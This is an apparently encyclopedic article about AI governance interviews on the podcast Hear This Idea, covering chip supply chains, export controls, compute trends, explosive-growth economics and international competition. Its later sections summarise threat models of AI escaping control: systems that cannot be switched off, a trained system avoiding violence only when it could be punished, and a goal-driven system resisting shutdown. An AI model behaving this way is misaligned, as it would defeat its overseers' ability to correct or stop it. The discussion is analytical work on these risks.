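# AI governance, policy and compute on the podcast Hear This Idea

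## The podcast and its interviews on AI governance

AI governance is the study and practice of how decisions by states, companies and other bodies shape the effects of artificial intelligence. The field is young, and much of its thinking has reached outsiders through long recorded conversations as well as papers. Between September 2021 and September 2024, Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti released eleven interviews on their podcast, *Hear This Idea*, about how the world might govern advanced AI, or about the chips, rivalries and historical precedents that bear on that question. They total almost 23 hours, and eight of them came out between February and August 2023.

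The guests use several of the same terms. *Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, which researchers usually count in arithmetic operations. *Compute governance* means steering AI development by monitoring, restricting or allocating access to advanced chips. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world, good or bad, would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Someone can expect transformative AI and still doubt that it threatens everyone's survival, and the hosts built their 2023 series around the distinction between those two claims.

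### The hosts and how they make an episode

Moorhouse and Righetti started the show as undergraduates at Cambridge, where Moorhouse studied philosophy and Righetti economics. In their introductory episode, they said they thought the work of the university's academics deserved to be heard outside the lecture hall. The oldest items in the podcast's feed date from 25 January 2020, although the EA Forum's wiki entry *Hear This Idea* gives the launch date as December 2019. Early guests talked about corruption, addiction and right-wing populism. Later episodes also covered climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time.

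Both hosts then took jobs related to the problems they asked about on the podcast. Both were research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford. Moorhouse then joined Longview Philanthropy, where the work included research on the governance of outer space, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Fin Moorhouse*. Moorhouse is now a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse* lists several papers written with the philosopher William MacAskill. Righetti briefly advised the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in December 2021, according to Open Philanthropy's *Luca Righetti*. Righetti has since moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and leads a team there on national security risks from advanced AI, according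 to GovAI's *Luca Righetti*.

The hosts describe the podcast on their website as "an entirely personal project" with no affiliation to their employers, but they and several guests moved in the same small circle. Michael Aird knew the hosts from FHI, and Jaime Sevilla had been a research fellow there. Ben Garfinkel and Guive Assadi worked at GovAI, which grew out of FHI. Carl Robichaud co-led the nuclear weapons programme at Longview, where Moorhouse has also worked. These ties probably helped the interviews get past introductions and into detail, but they also make agreement among these guests weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. The hosts seem to have been aware of the problem, since "Should we argue with guests more?" is one of the topics in the episode they made in July 2022 to celebrate their first fifty. The interviews with Gillian Hadfield, Chris Miller and Jon Y are useful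 partly because these guests, who came from academic law, academic history and YouTube, are less close to this circle.

Each episode is one long conversation, almost always with one guest. Of the eleven, the shortest is Miller's at 32 minutes and the longest is Robichaud's at 3 hours 42 minutes; six of the other nine run for more than an hour and three quarters. Each episode has a page on the website. In 2021 the hosts used these pages for their own articles, with links and reading suggestions, and told listeners of several episodes that the article was not a transcript. Later they offered full transcripts. The short notes in the podcast feed mostly list topics, often as questions ("Is AI really an arms race?" in Katja Grace's case), so readers can seldom learn from them what the guest thought. The notes also contain mistakes. For example, those for Tamay Besiroglu's episode on economic growth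 still open with a line about open-source models, left over from Elizabeth Seger's episode two months earlier.

### The 2023 series

On 24 February 2023 the hosts released a 2-hour-40-minute reading of an article instead of an interview. The article was *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, which Benjamin Hilton had written for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The hosts explained that they were planning a run of AI episodes over the following months and wanted listeners to hear first why AI might pose existential threats. They did not expect to make a better introduction than the article.

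Miller's episode followed on 2 March. Moorhouse and Righetti presented it as a primer on how AI had developed so far, before the series looked ahead. Two weeks later, they introduced Sevilla's episode by setting out the argument that the series was meant to examine. Its first claim is that AI is likely to become transformatively powerful within the lifetimes of people now alive, and its second is that such AI could end in catastrophe unless people use it very carefully. Sevilla's episode dealt with the first claim through trends in compute, algorithms and data.

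After that, the hosts followed their plan more loosely. Garfinkel's episode came two months later, after interviews on cash transfers and the far future, and the hosts stopped marking episodes as part of a series. When the second claim came up, the discussion was fairly critical. Garfinkel discussed how the existing arguments for risk had held up. Aird went through the basic case for working on existential risk from AI, and three days later Grace went through counterarguments to it. The hosts had largely left the full case for alarm to the 80,000 Hours article, so the interviews are more useful for testing that case than for learning it.

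The table gives the eleven interviews in order of release, with each guest's post at the time.

| No. | Date | Guest | Affiliation at the time | Length | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 27 Sept 2021 | Gillian Hadfield | University of Toronto; Schwartz Reisman Institute | 1 h 50 min | Could "regulatory markets" help governments keep pace with AI? |
| 58 | 16 Feb 2023 | Carl Robichaud | Longview Philanthropy | 3 h 42 min | What does the history of nuclear risk teach about other technologies? |
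| 59 | 2 Mar 2023 | Chris Miller | Tufts University | 32 min | How did chips become a matter of military and industrial strategy? |
| 60 | 15 Mar 2023 | Jaime Sevilla | Epoch | 1 h 31 min | How fast are the inputs to AI growing, and can the growth last? |
| 63 | 13 May 2023 | Ben Garfinkel | GovAI; University of Oxford | 2 h 58 min | What are the open questions in AI governance? |
| 64 | 7 June 2023 | Michael Aird | Rethink Priorities | 3 h 13 min | Which strategies would reduce existential risk from AI? |
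| 65 | 10 June 2023 | Katja Grace | AI Impacts | 1 h 44 min | Does the case for existential risk hold up, and should AI slow down? |
| 67 | 18 July 2023 | Guive Assadi | GovAI | 2 h | Will humanity choose its future, or will competition decide it? |
| 69 | 31 Aug 2023 | Jon Y | Asianometry (YouTube channel) | 1 h 47 min | Who makes advanced chips, and what makes it so hard? |
| 77 | 25 July 2024 | Elizabeth Seger | Demos | 1 h 21 min | When do the risks of releasing a model's weights outweigh the benefits? |
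| 79 | 14 Sept 2024 | Tamay Besiroglu | Epoch AI | 2 h 9 min | Could AI cause explosive economic growth? |

Robichaud's interview came out eight days before the hosts announced the series. It is mainly about nuclear weapons, but is included here because Robichaud and the hosts also discussed early plans for international control of atomic energy and what those plans imply for newer technologies.

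The hosts had covered AI before. Sevilla, then a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, first appeared on 24 July 2020 to discuss forecasting, causal inference in social science, and quantum computing. In May 2021 the economist Phil Trammell discussed a working paper on growth under transformative AI. A few other interviews cover related topics: Michael Cohen (#66) and Joe Carlsmith (#76) on the technical problem of AI systems with unwanted goals, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (#74) on bioweapons, and Max Smeets (#83) on cyberweapons.

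### FHI, GovAI and Epoch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, with money from James Martin. Its purpose was to let a few researchers from several disciplines work on large questions about humanity's future without the usual academic pressures. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that its first big subject was the ethics of human enhancement. AI became its main subject almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). By then FHI had held its first conference on AI and hired two technical safety researchers. Sandberg writes that the institute tended to take up a neglected topic, show that progress was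 possible, and let the topic go once a field had formed around it. FHI closed in April 2024, after years of friction with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, its administrative home.

GovAI is a good example of a topic that FHI let go, though the split was not planned that way. Allan Dafoe, who then taught the international politics of AI at Oxford, founded GovAI within FHI in 2018 to succeed a group at Yale and another at Oxford. It became an independent nonprofit in 2021. GovAI told supporters at the time that the immediate cause was Dafoe's senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not allow a dual appointment, and GovAI's standing as a university centre depended on Dafoe. Lower administrative costs also appealed to the staff, and most of the centre's members already worked elsewhere.

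A commenter on the announcement objected to the new arrangement, asking how a body whose co-leader worked for DeepMind could do impartial research on regulating AI companies. Someone replying on GovAI's behalf promised that people with a clear conflict of interest would step back from the decisions concerned, and that no single sector, whether industry, policy or academia, would hold a majority on the board. GovAI later published a formal conflict-of-interest policy. It also reported taking no money from private companies. Its early funders included Open Philanthropy, where Righetti worked during the 2023 series.

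Garfinkel was acting director at the time of the interview and now leads GovAI. The organisation says its central concern is the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security, and it groups most of its research under responsible development by companies, regulation, international governance and compute governance. It also trains newcomers through fellowships and visitor programmes, and its alumni have gone to governments, think tanks, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. GovAI therefore influences policy through its alumni as well as its publications, and those alumni may now represent either side in negotiations between companies and regulators.

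Epoch is the youngest of these organizations. Sevilla, Besiroglu and several colleagues launched it in 2022 to measure and forecast trends in AI, beginning with the compute used to train notable models. The hosts described it as a team of researchers in March 2023, and by September 2024 as a research institute under its present name, Epoch AI. Besiroglu, its associate director at the time of the interview, left in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Unlike GovAI, Epoch AI mainly supplies numbers to these debates, and people with opposite views on policy can use the same ones.

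### A crowded year

The dates of the interviews matter because public policy on AI changed so much around them. In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chipmaking in the United States. On 7 October the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, three months before Miller's episode came out, and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, one day before Sevilla's. In the notes for Sevilla's episode, the hosts marvelled at the progress of the last few months, "even weeks".

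On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The hosts later asked Grace about the letter. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Aird's and Grace's episodes appeared within the next two weeks. On 21 July, three days after Assadi's episode, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

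Jon Y's episode of 31 August was the last of the 2023 group, and several of that year's largest events in AI governance came after it. The United States tightened its chip controls on 17 October. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November for the first AI Safety Summit. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November and took him back within days. In December, EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act.

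Most of the guests were therefore talking about government action that had not yet happened. Only Seger and Besiroglu spoke after the executive order, the summit and the European agreement, and Hadfield spoke more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Seger's episode came out in late July 2024, but the hosts had recorded it before Meta released its Llama 3.1 models that month, and they added a note to warn listeners.

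The podcast has since slowed down. Its hosts released seventeen numbered episodes in 2023, eight in 2024 and two in 2025. The second 2025 episode, an interview with the economist Dean Spears about population (#84), came out on 1 November after a gap of more than seven months. In its notes, Moorhouse and Righetti wrote that they still meant to make new episodes, "but less frequently from now". They had released no more by 5 April 2026. Moorhouse also interviews guests for another podcast, ForeCast.

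## Chips and computing power: Chris Miller, Jaime Sevilla, Jon Y and Tamay Besiroglu

Four of the eleven guests talked mainly about hardware or its effects on the economy. Compute governance depends on these subjects because a government that wants to use chips to steer AI has to know who can make them, how many a developer needs and how fast that number falls.

### How chips became a strategic industry

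A chip is a piece of silicon with tiny circuits carved into it. Switches called transistors turn the circuits on and off to produce the ones and zeros of computing, Miller told the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview that History News Network carried. The US government was among the first large buyers. Early chipmakers got their big orders in the 1960s for the guidance computers of the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II missile, Miller writes in *Chip War* (2022). Texas Instruments then built laser-guided bombs for use in Vietnam. By the late 1970s the Pentagon had given up on matching the Soviet Union tank for tank and was relying on guided weapons and sensors instead, so American strategy came to depend on having better chips than the Soviets.

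Military orders could start a chip industry but not keep it at the leading edge. The Soviet industry struggled because it had no consumer market, according to Lux Capital's notes to another interview with Miller. American firms could also sell chips for calculators and computers, which spread the cost of each improvement over far more chips. Jon Y thought the industry still depended on consumer demand in 2023, when Apple's orders for iPhone chips paid for each new generation of manufacturing.

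The Taiwanese company TSMC has gained most from this. Morris Chang, a veteran of Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government and technology from the Dutch firm Philips. TSMC makes chips that other companies design, so it can pool orders from firms that compete with one another. Miller writes in his book that TSMC "builds almost all the world's most advanced processor chips", as quoted by the host of a Carnegie Council interview.

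Other governments have spent heavily to get the same result and mostly failed. In the Hear This Idea episode *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Jon Y blamed a lack of customers more than a lack of skill. A newcomer needs someone to teach it, and the leaders keep advancing while it learns. Japan's Rapidus, for example, planned to make 2-nanometre chips in 2027, one or two years after Jon Y expected TSMC, Samsung and Intel to have them. By the time a new factory is ready, the best customers have gone elsewhere, and it has nobody to pay for its next round of learning.

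The CHIPS Act of August 2022 tried to bring some of this production back to America with $39 billion in incentives for factories, plus a tax credit. Companies that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. Moorhouse and Righetti asked Miller what the act signalled about attitudes to compute governance. The China condition is probably the best clue, since it treats the location of chip factories as a security question. But the act was meant to secure America's supply, and it set up no system for tracking chips or the models that people train on them. Other rules would have to cover how people use the chips.

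Jon Y, who lives in Taiwan, also doubted that TSMC wanted money most. The company pays little tax anyway, and it asks Taiwan's government for power, water and cleared land, which it has to fight for in the United States. Some Taiwanese talked of America "stealing" TSMC. The company's first Arizona factory began volume production in late 2024, though TSMC still introduced its newest processes in Taiwan.

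### From a design to a working chip

The supply chain starts with a designer such as Nvidia or Apple, which sends its plans to a factory, or *fab*. There, lithography machines project the pattern from a template, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Etching machines cut the pattern into the wafer, and other machines deposit materials or implant ions. A packaging firm then prepares the finished chip, and a manufacturer builds it into a phone or a server. Jon Y compared lithography to a printing press because it lets a fab make chips in bulk instead of drawing each one.

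Some of these steps depend on very few companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which fabs use to make the most advanced chips, though Canon and Nikon also have a strong share of the market for older deep ultraviolet machines. Japan makes much of the light-sensitive coating and many of the blank masks, and only two or three firms, in Austria and Japan, make the machines that write patterns onto masks. TSMC dominates the fabrication of the most advanced chips, but many other companies make far larger numbers of cheap ones. Controlling the handful of factories that make the best chips is therefore at least conceivable, though controlling chips in general would be hopeless.

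China has control points of its own in rare earths and other refined minerals. Jon Y was unsure how strong these were, because other countries used to refine the same minerals and could presumably do so again.

Nvidia's lead in chip design owes a good deal to software. Programmers write AI code on top of its CUDA platform, and Jon Y likened the resulting advantage to that of Windows.

Jon Y thought memory was the main technical bottleneck for AI. The arithmetic in an AI chip is simple, mostly multiplying and adding, but the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters from separate memory chips. The hosts recalled from one of Jon Y's videos that fetching data from off the chip uses about 200 times as much energy as the arithmetic. This matters for any rule that measures chips by operations per second, because a chip with modest arithmetic speed but fast memory may be very good at running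 models. Epoch AI has since changed how it measures chips, and its *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that compares chips for running models by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic.

The interview's predictions about shortages were less accurate. Jon Y expected talk of a chip shortage to fade once TSMC had time to add capacity. He said high-performance computing made up about 7% of TSMC's revenue, compared with 20% for Apple. The hosts took this to mean that TSMC could "easily" supply ten times as much AI hardware by changing which customers it served. But giving AI all of Apple's share would only raise its own from 7% to 27%, less than a fourfold increase. Demand then grew faster than Jon Y expected. In May 2026, Sevilla and Luke Emberson found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity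 to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla*.

### Sevilla's three trends

In Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, Sevilla attributed roughly half of past progress to compute and roughly half to algorithms. Data, the third trend Epoch tracked, had rarely limited progress until then.

Epoch estimated training compute in two ways. Where a paper named the hardware and training time, the researchers multiplied the chips' speed by the hours they ran. Otherwise they counted the operations the model needs to process one piece of data and multiplied by the number of pieces. They used both methods on some models to check that the answers agreed. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 20 months or so as chips improved. After that it doubled every six months, because developers were also spending more.

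Over a given number of months, compute grows by a factor of 2^(months ÷ doubling time). If it doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in one year, 64-fold in three and about a million-fold in ten. Sevilla projected less growth over ten years, roughly 100,000-fold, using a model in which spending eventually reaches a ceiling. He pointed out that chips are physical objects and that factories need time to make them.

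Efficiency gains compound with this. Erdil and Besiroglu had found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in image recognition halved every nine months. They estimated how much compute AlexNet, an old design, would have needed to match modern systems, because modern designs show their advantage only at large scale. Halving every nine months cuts the requirement 16-fold over three years. If the image-recognition rate holds for other tasks, a developer with 64 times the compute could then do what would once have taken about 1,000 times as much. In 2024 Besiroglu gave a similar figure, about eight months, for vision and language models.

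Sevilla said that exponential growth in inputs had produced roughly linear gains on technical measures of performance, but that useful abilities can appear suddenly as those measures improve.

Sevilla expected developers to run out of high-quality training text, such as books and Wikipedia, within the decade, and of lower-quality text, such as social media posts, in the next. The largest models were training on about a trillion words, around 7,000 times the 140 million that Epoch guessed a child hears before adulthood. Sevilla took this as evidence that models could learn from much less, and expected scarcity to push researchers towards transcribed video, text written by models and better selection of data. In 2024 Epoch revised the forecast to say that developers would be using the whole stock of public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032.

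The compute trend has held up well. In the first episode of Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, Sevilla expected a further 10,000-fold increase by the end of the decade. At fourfold growth a year, that would take about six years and eight months, or until late 2029 counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Epoch was therefore still forecasting roughly the growth rate that Sevilla gave on *Hear This Idea*.

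### Chips as a point of control

Computing power is easier to control than algorithms, which can be emailed abroad. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power, so officials can count the chips and find the building. Only a few companies can supply the hardware. Besiroglu gave similar reasons for thinking that limits on compute were the kind of regulation most likely to slow AI.

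The United States has used this control mainly against China. Its October 2022 rules limited chips' processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. The rules also covered chips made abroad with American technology, including TSMC's. Nvidia responded with a version for China whose connections were just slow enough to comply. In October 2023 the government stopped using connection speed as a criterion, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

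Policy then reversed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on chip sales to most of the world, and in May the Trump administration withdrew them. The Trump administration also began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, and by August had agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. By then the controls were a bargaining tool as well as a security measure, which makes them hard to judge as a test of compute governance. Epoch AI was still writing about "China's compute gap" in November 2026, in a report on a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia.

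Chip controls can fail in several ways. Advanced chips are small and valuable, so smugglers can route them through front companies in third countries. The 2022 rules were written for shipments of hardware, but a developer can also rent time on chips over the internet, as small AI companies everywhere do. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it without the chips that trained it.

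Export controls cannot stop AI training from becoming more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 160 of the same chips in four years. Moorhouse mentioned that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had recently trained an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $20, when the original had cost something like $50,000. Besiroglu concluded that a lasting ban on a given ability would need ever wider surveillance. But efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips, so controls can keep a rival behind the frontier even when they cannot keep it from reaching last year's level. Garfinkel suggested in the same series that chip controls might also raise the risk of war.

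The series had no episode with Lennart Heim, then GovAI's specialist in compute governance, and it is weaker for that. In 2023 Heim gave long interviews to 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute about practical questions, such as how regulators might learn who holds large numbers of chips and what cloud companies should know about their customers. 80,000 Hours called its episode *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*. The second half of the title is the important part, because Heim saw control over chips as a way to gain time while training was still expensive.

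### Besiroglu and explosive growth

Rich economies grow by 2% or 3% a year. "Explosive growth" means about ten times that. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has used a threshold of 30% a year, at which world output would double every two to three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) describes three ways AI might cause explosive growth and nine objections. Besiroglu covered most of this in the Hear This Idea episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*.

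The main argument concerns increasing returns. Suppose AI can replace human workers, so that money can buy more labour as easily as more machines, and let X stand for all of these inputs together. If ideas stay the same, doubling X roughly doubles output, so output grows with X^s, where s is about 1. But some of the new workers do research, and their ideas, A, make everyone else more productive. Ideas grow with X^r, where r is about 0.3. Output Y is then:

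Y = A · X^s ∝ X^(s + r) ≈ X^1.3

Doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2^1.3, or about 2.5. An economy that reinvests the extra output will grow faster and faster. Besiroglu thinks this happened for most of history, when more food meant more people, who came up with more ideas. The loop broke when richer families stopped having more children, and AI could restore it.

Acceleration requires only that s + r exceed 1, so the argument can hold even if ideas become much harder to find. The estimate of 0.3 comes from the paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, but the evidence for it is thin. Besiroglu said that such estimates rest on effectively three data points.

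Acceleration can also be very slow. If the economy reinvests a fixed share of output and ideas keep pace with inputs, an exponent of 1.3 means that growth doubles only when inputs have grown tenfold. Growth that starts at 3% a year would take about 130 years to reach 30%, and growth that starts at 10% would take about 29. Increasing returns, which Besiroglu found the most persuasive of the three arguments, would therefore matter this century only if something else first caused a large jump in growth.

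The second argument could account for the jump. Even without new ideas, an economy could grow very fast by building digital workers if they were cheap enough. Besiroglu noted that some estimates put the human brain's computation close to that of one Nvidia H100 chip. He thought that a digital worker costing $100,000 a year might still be cheap enough if investment were high. Nobody knows whether software can match the brain's efficiency.

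The third argument depends on only one burst of automation. Besiroglu estimated that if AI took over 80% or 90% of tasks within two or three decades, output might rise 100-fold or 1,000-fold. That is growth of between 17% and 41% a year, so the slower cases fall short of the 30% threshold.

When Moorhouse pressed the objections, Besiroglu said he expected regulation to cause a delay of perhaps several years, but doubted that governments would give up so much wealth for good. From the late 1700s, Britain tried to stop its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, with six government departments involved, and failed partly because it forgot to restrict the tools that made the machines. Less wealth is at stake in nuclear power, the apparent counterexample, since spending on energy is only about 5% of world output, while labour takes 65% to 70%. The British case is weaker support than it seems,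 because Britain wanted the growth for itself and was only trying to keep it from others, and a government that feared the technology would behave differently.

On power, Besiroglu answered that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use. At 30% annual growth, output would rise 1,000-fold in about 26 years. Without large gains in efficiency, the supply of solar energy would therefore limit how long explosive growth lasted more than whether it began. The more immediate problem is how quickly people can build power stations and grids. By Jon Y's figures, TSMC alone used 7% or 8% of Taiwan's energy before any such boom.

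Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at close to 80%, and at about three in four if AI can replace most workers. The first figure can hardly be higher than the second, so three in four is the more sensible reading. Even that is more confident than the paper, which described explosive growth as plausible but high confidence as unwarranted. Many economists are more cautious still, as Clancy and Besiroglu acknowledged in *The Great Inflection* before debating the point. Besiroglu's forecast does not depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, after leaving Epoch AI, Besiroglu called the "intelligence explosion" an unhelpful concept.

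Besiroglu also suggested that the feedback loop might start in software research before it reached the wider economy. Besiroglu and colleagues had measured how research effort translates into better software, partly by studying Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its contributors test each proposed change in games against the existing version, so the researchers could compare the number of tests with the compute that successful changes saved. Doubling the research effort slightly less than doubled the rate of improvement. More effort alone would therefore bring diminishing returns, but Besiroglu argued that progress could still speed up if compute doubled as well.

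Moorhouse objected that language models had barely changed the statistics for productivity or growth, although some people had predicted that GPT-4 would. Besiroglu agreed that this counted against the models of 2024, but thought it was weak evidence about later systems that could replace most workers. His answer is fair, but it also means that growth statistics can't be strong evidence against the theory until such systems are widely used. Until then, the best test is probably whether faster progress in AI research starts to raise output in industries that do not make AI.

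## Competition and international coordination: Ben Garfinkel, Guive Assadi and Carl Robichaud

Besiroglu doubted that governments would permanently give up the wealth from explosive growth. Before holding back, governments also have to consider what their rivals will do. Garfinkel, Assadi and Robichaud each drew on history to discuss whether rivals can agree to leave an advantage unused.

### AI's lasting effects

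The Industrial Revolution caused upheavals that people eventually got over, such as the rush of workers into cities, but it also changed the world permanently. In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel said that GovAI concentrates on effects of AI that could also be permanent, and described three that might be bad.

Automation could weaken democracy. If software can do everything people can do, most people will have nothing to contribute through their labour, and rulers will be able to enforce the law without them. Garfinkel pointed out that modern democracy has been common for only about a century. AI could also make war more likely. A leading state may take risks to stop a rival from overtaking it, and better tracking technology could make a state fear that it would lose its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. AI systems could also get out of control, because developers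 don't understand well how they work but are giving them more freedom to act.

Garfinkel put the chance of some of the political harms, such as damage to democracy, above 10%. His estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI this century wavered between low and mid single-digit percentages, and he said that 20% was not an unusual estimate in his field. He still thought that people who care about the long run should probably work on loss of control first, because he could see more clearly how they might prevent it.

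### The argument from competitive pressure

Moorhouse asked what a centre for the governance of the Industrial Revolution could have achieved. Garfinkel thought it would probably have achieved very little, and he made the same point about the Neolithic Revolution, when people in the Near East gradually took up farming after about 10,000 BC. Farming produced more food from the same land. Populations grew denser, states and hierarchies emerged, and slavery and disease probably became more common. Someone who foresaw all this at the start could not have secured the extra food without the empires, because farming states could take land from people who kept hunting and gathering. Similarly, countries that hesitated to industrialise became easier to colonise.

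Modern states can meet to negotiate, but Garfinkel argued that an agreement to give up something advantageous has to hold indefinitely. Even a 5,000-year ban on farming would only have delayed the shift to agriculture if somebody had planted crops when the ban broke down.

Loss of control is different because no company or government gains from a system that does what no one intended. If researchers learn to make systems reliable, or to recognise unreliable ones, before developers release anything too dangerous, developers will use those methods out of self-interest. Trustworthy systems could then help to contain the occasional bad one. If the methods come too late, the damage could be permanent, because everyone is dead or nobody can switch the systems off. People can improve the odds by doing more safety research and allowing more time before a release.

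The historical part of this argument is fairly weak evidence about treaties. Nobody tried to coordinate against farming, so its spread can't show that such attempts fail. Many scholars make a related claim, that war becomes more likely when a rising state threatens to overtake a leading one, but Garfinkel said it was very hard to know whether a particular war would have happened anyway. It is at least as hard to know what would otherwise have happened in 8000 BC. Competition may also leave more room for choice than the farming example suggests. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* mentions political constitutions and features of world religions that have lasted although they do not seem to be the most competitive options.

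A bigger problem with Garfinkel's exception for safety is that developers will willingly adopt safe methods only if they sacrifice little by doing so. If a reliable system is slower or weaker than an unreliable one, a state that insists on reliability is in much the same position as the hunter-gatherers. Garfinkel came close to granting this later in the interview, when he said that trade-offs between safety and military capability were unlike the problems that self-enforcing agreements can solve. His argument therefore supports work to reduce the sacrifices safety requires, but it gives little reason to expect states to accept large ones.

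Garfinkel thought that present choices could also affect the risk of war, at least for a while. If the Cold War were replayed with slightly different starting conditions, he guessed, one superpower would use nuclear weapons against the other at least a tenth of the time. But the longer the period, the harder it is to explain why war would never happen. Moorhouse replied that nuclear risk seemed to have fallen since the Cold War, and Garfinkel agreed that it might fall fast enough to limit the total risk. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of war over a century. If the annual risk is 1% in the first decade and halves in each decade after that, the total never exceeds about 18%. An agreement on AI might likewise provide most of its benefit in the early decades, if the temptation to break it fades.

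### Why states are harder to restrain than companies

Garfinkel thought competition had recently led Microsoft and Alphabet to release chatbots sooner than they otherwise would have, even though the chatbots still made up facts. Microsoft had released one with its Bing search engine, and Alphabet, which depends on Google search for much of its revenue, rushed out a competitor called Bard.

But he could not imagine an American company releasing a system that it thought had a 50% chance of killing everyone, just to beat another American company. Two companies in that position would prefer a ban on both, and they could ask their government for one. He found it easier to believe that a company would ignore a speculative 0.25% chance of disaster. On this view, the main danger from commercial competition is that people will convince themselves to ignore small or uncertain risks.

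States have no government above them to ask. International institutions exist, but "none of them have tanks". Losing is also worse for a state, since a company that comes second loses market share while a country may face military force. Garfinkel recalled stories that some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, thought the first test might ignite the atmosphere. He was unsure what odds they gave, but could see why people in a world war might accept such a risk. The comparison fits AI only if states think they are in a similar contest, and Grace doubted on the same podcast that AI is an arms race.

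Some international agreements need no enforcement. Moorhouse gave the example of air traffic codes, which no country gains by breaking. An agreement to delay a powerful AI system would need enforcement, because a country that breaks it may get the system first.

### How strong is the case for existential risk?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and later Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, made the classic argument for existential risk. Garfinkel divided it into three claims.

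Garfinkel objected to the claim that an AI system will suddenly become far more powerful than anything before it, largely by rewriting its own code. He compared the claimed jump to world output rising 1,000-fold in a day, though he admitted that he might be exaggerating. He argued that developers improve modern systems by training them over a long period with huge amounts of data and compute, and that the code matters less.

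Another claim is that a very capable system could have almost any goal, including one that no person would want. Garfinkel accepted this.

The remaining claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that most goals would give a system reasons to do harmful things. Even a system that only counts grains of sand in North America can count better if nobody shuts it down. Garfinkel objected that developers do not choose a system at random from all possible systems. Most possible aeroplane designs have some windows open, but nobody builds airliners like that. He also imagined training a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track. Adding a million forks further on would create many more routes past the stopping point, but it would not make it harder to teach the train to stop.

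Moorhouse found these analogies hand-wavy, because a toy train cannot work out that someone is training it, and much of the worry about advanced AI is that it could. Garfinkel discussed that worry separately. If developers penalise a system for violence, it may come to avoid violence altogether, or only when someone can punish it. He thought people in his field dismissed the first outcome too quickly. Evolution sometimes rewarded killing, yet most people are strongly averse to it, and would refuse to kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands for $10 even if nobody would ever know. But evolution also produced people without this aversion, and others who care about digital minds in distant galaxies, which no one would have predicted from what it rewarded, so Garfinkel did not think anyone should be calm about AI.

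He thought further study would probably show that the risk was lower than people in his field believed. (The transcript has "higher", but only "lower" fits the rest of the passage.) He gave perhaps a 10% chance that filling the gaps would make the arguments very strong. Part of his reason was that researchers had become less worried about extinction from climate change and nuclear war as they learned more. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they include only risks that turned out smaller than people feared, and so can't show how often study finds that a risk is larger than people feared.

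Righetti asked Garfinkel how his views had changed since an interview with 80,000 Hours a few years earlier. Garfinkel mostly described changes in the field. He said the arguments had become more complete since 2016, though he still found them unconvincing in places. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had made policymakers more willing to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, without dismissing it. Researchers could also connect current decisions to future risks more clearly. Before, they had either speculated in the abstract or studied things like Facebook's recommendation algorithms for hints about much more advanced systems.

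Garfinkel's criticism of self-improvement has held up less well than the rest. In November 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AI development might soon involve few humans or none. AI systems would then do the research and training that lead to better systems, which is compatible with machine learning. His objection to a jump within a day still stands, but self-improvement does not need to be that fast to be dangerous.

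### The questions that Garfinkel wanted answered

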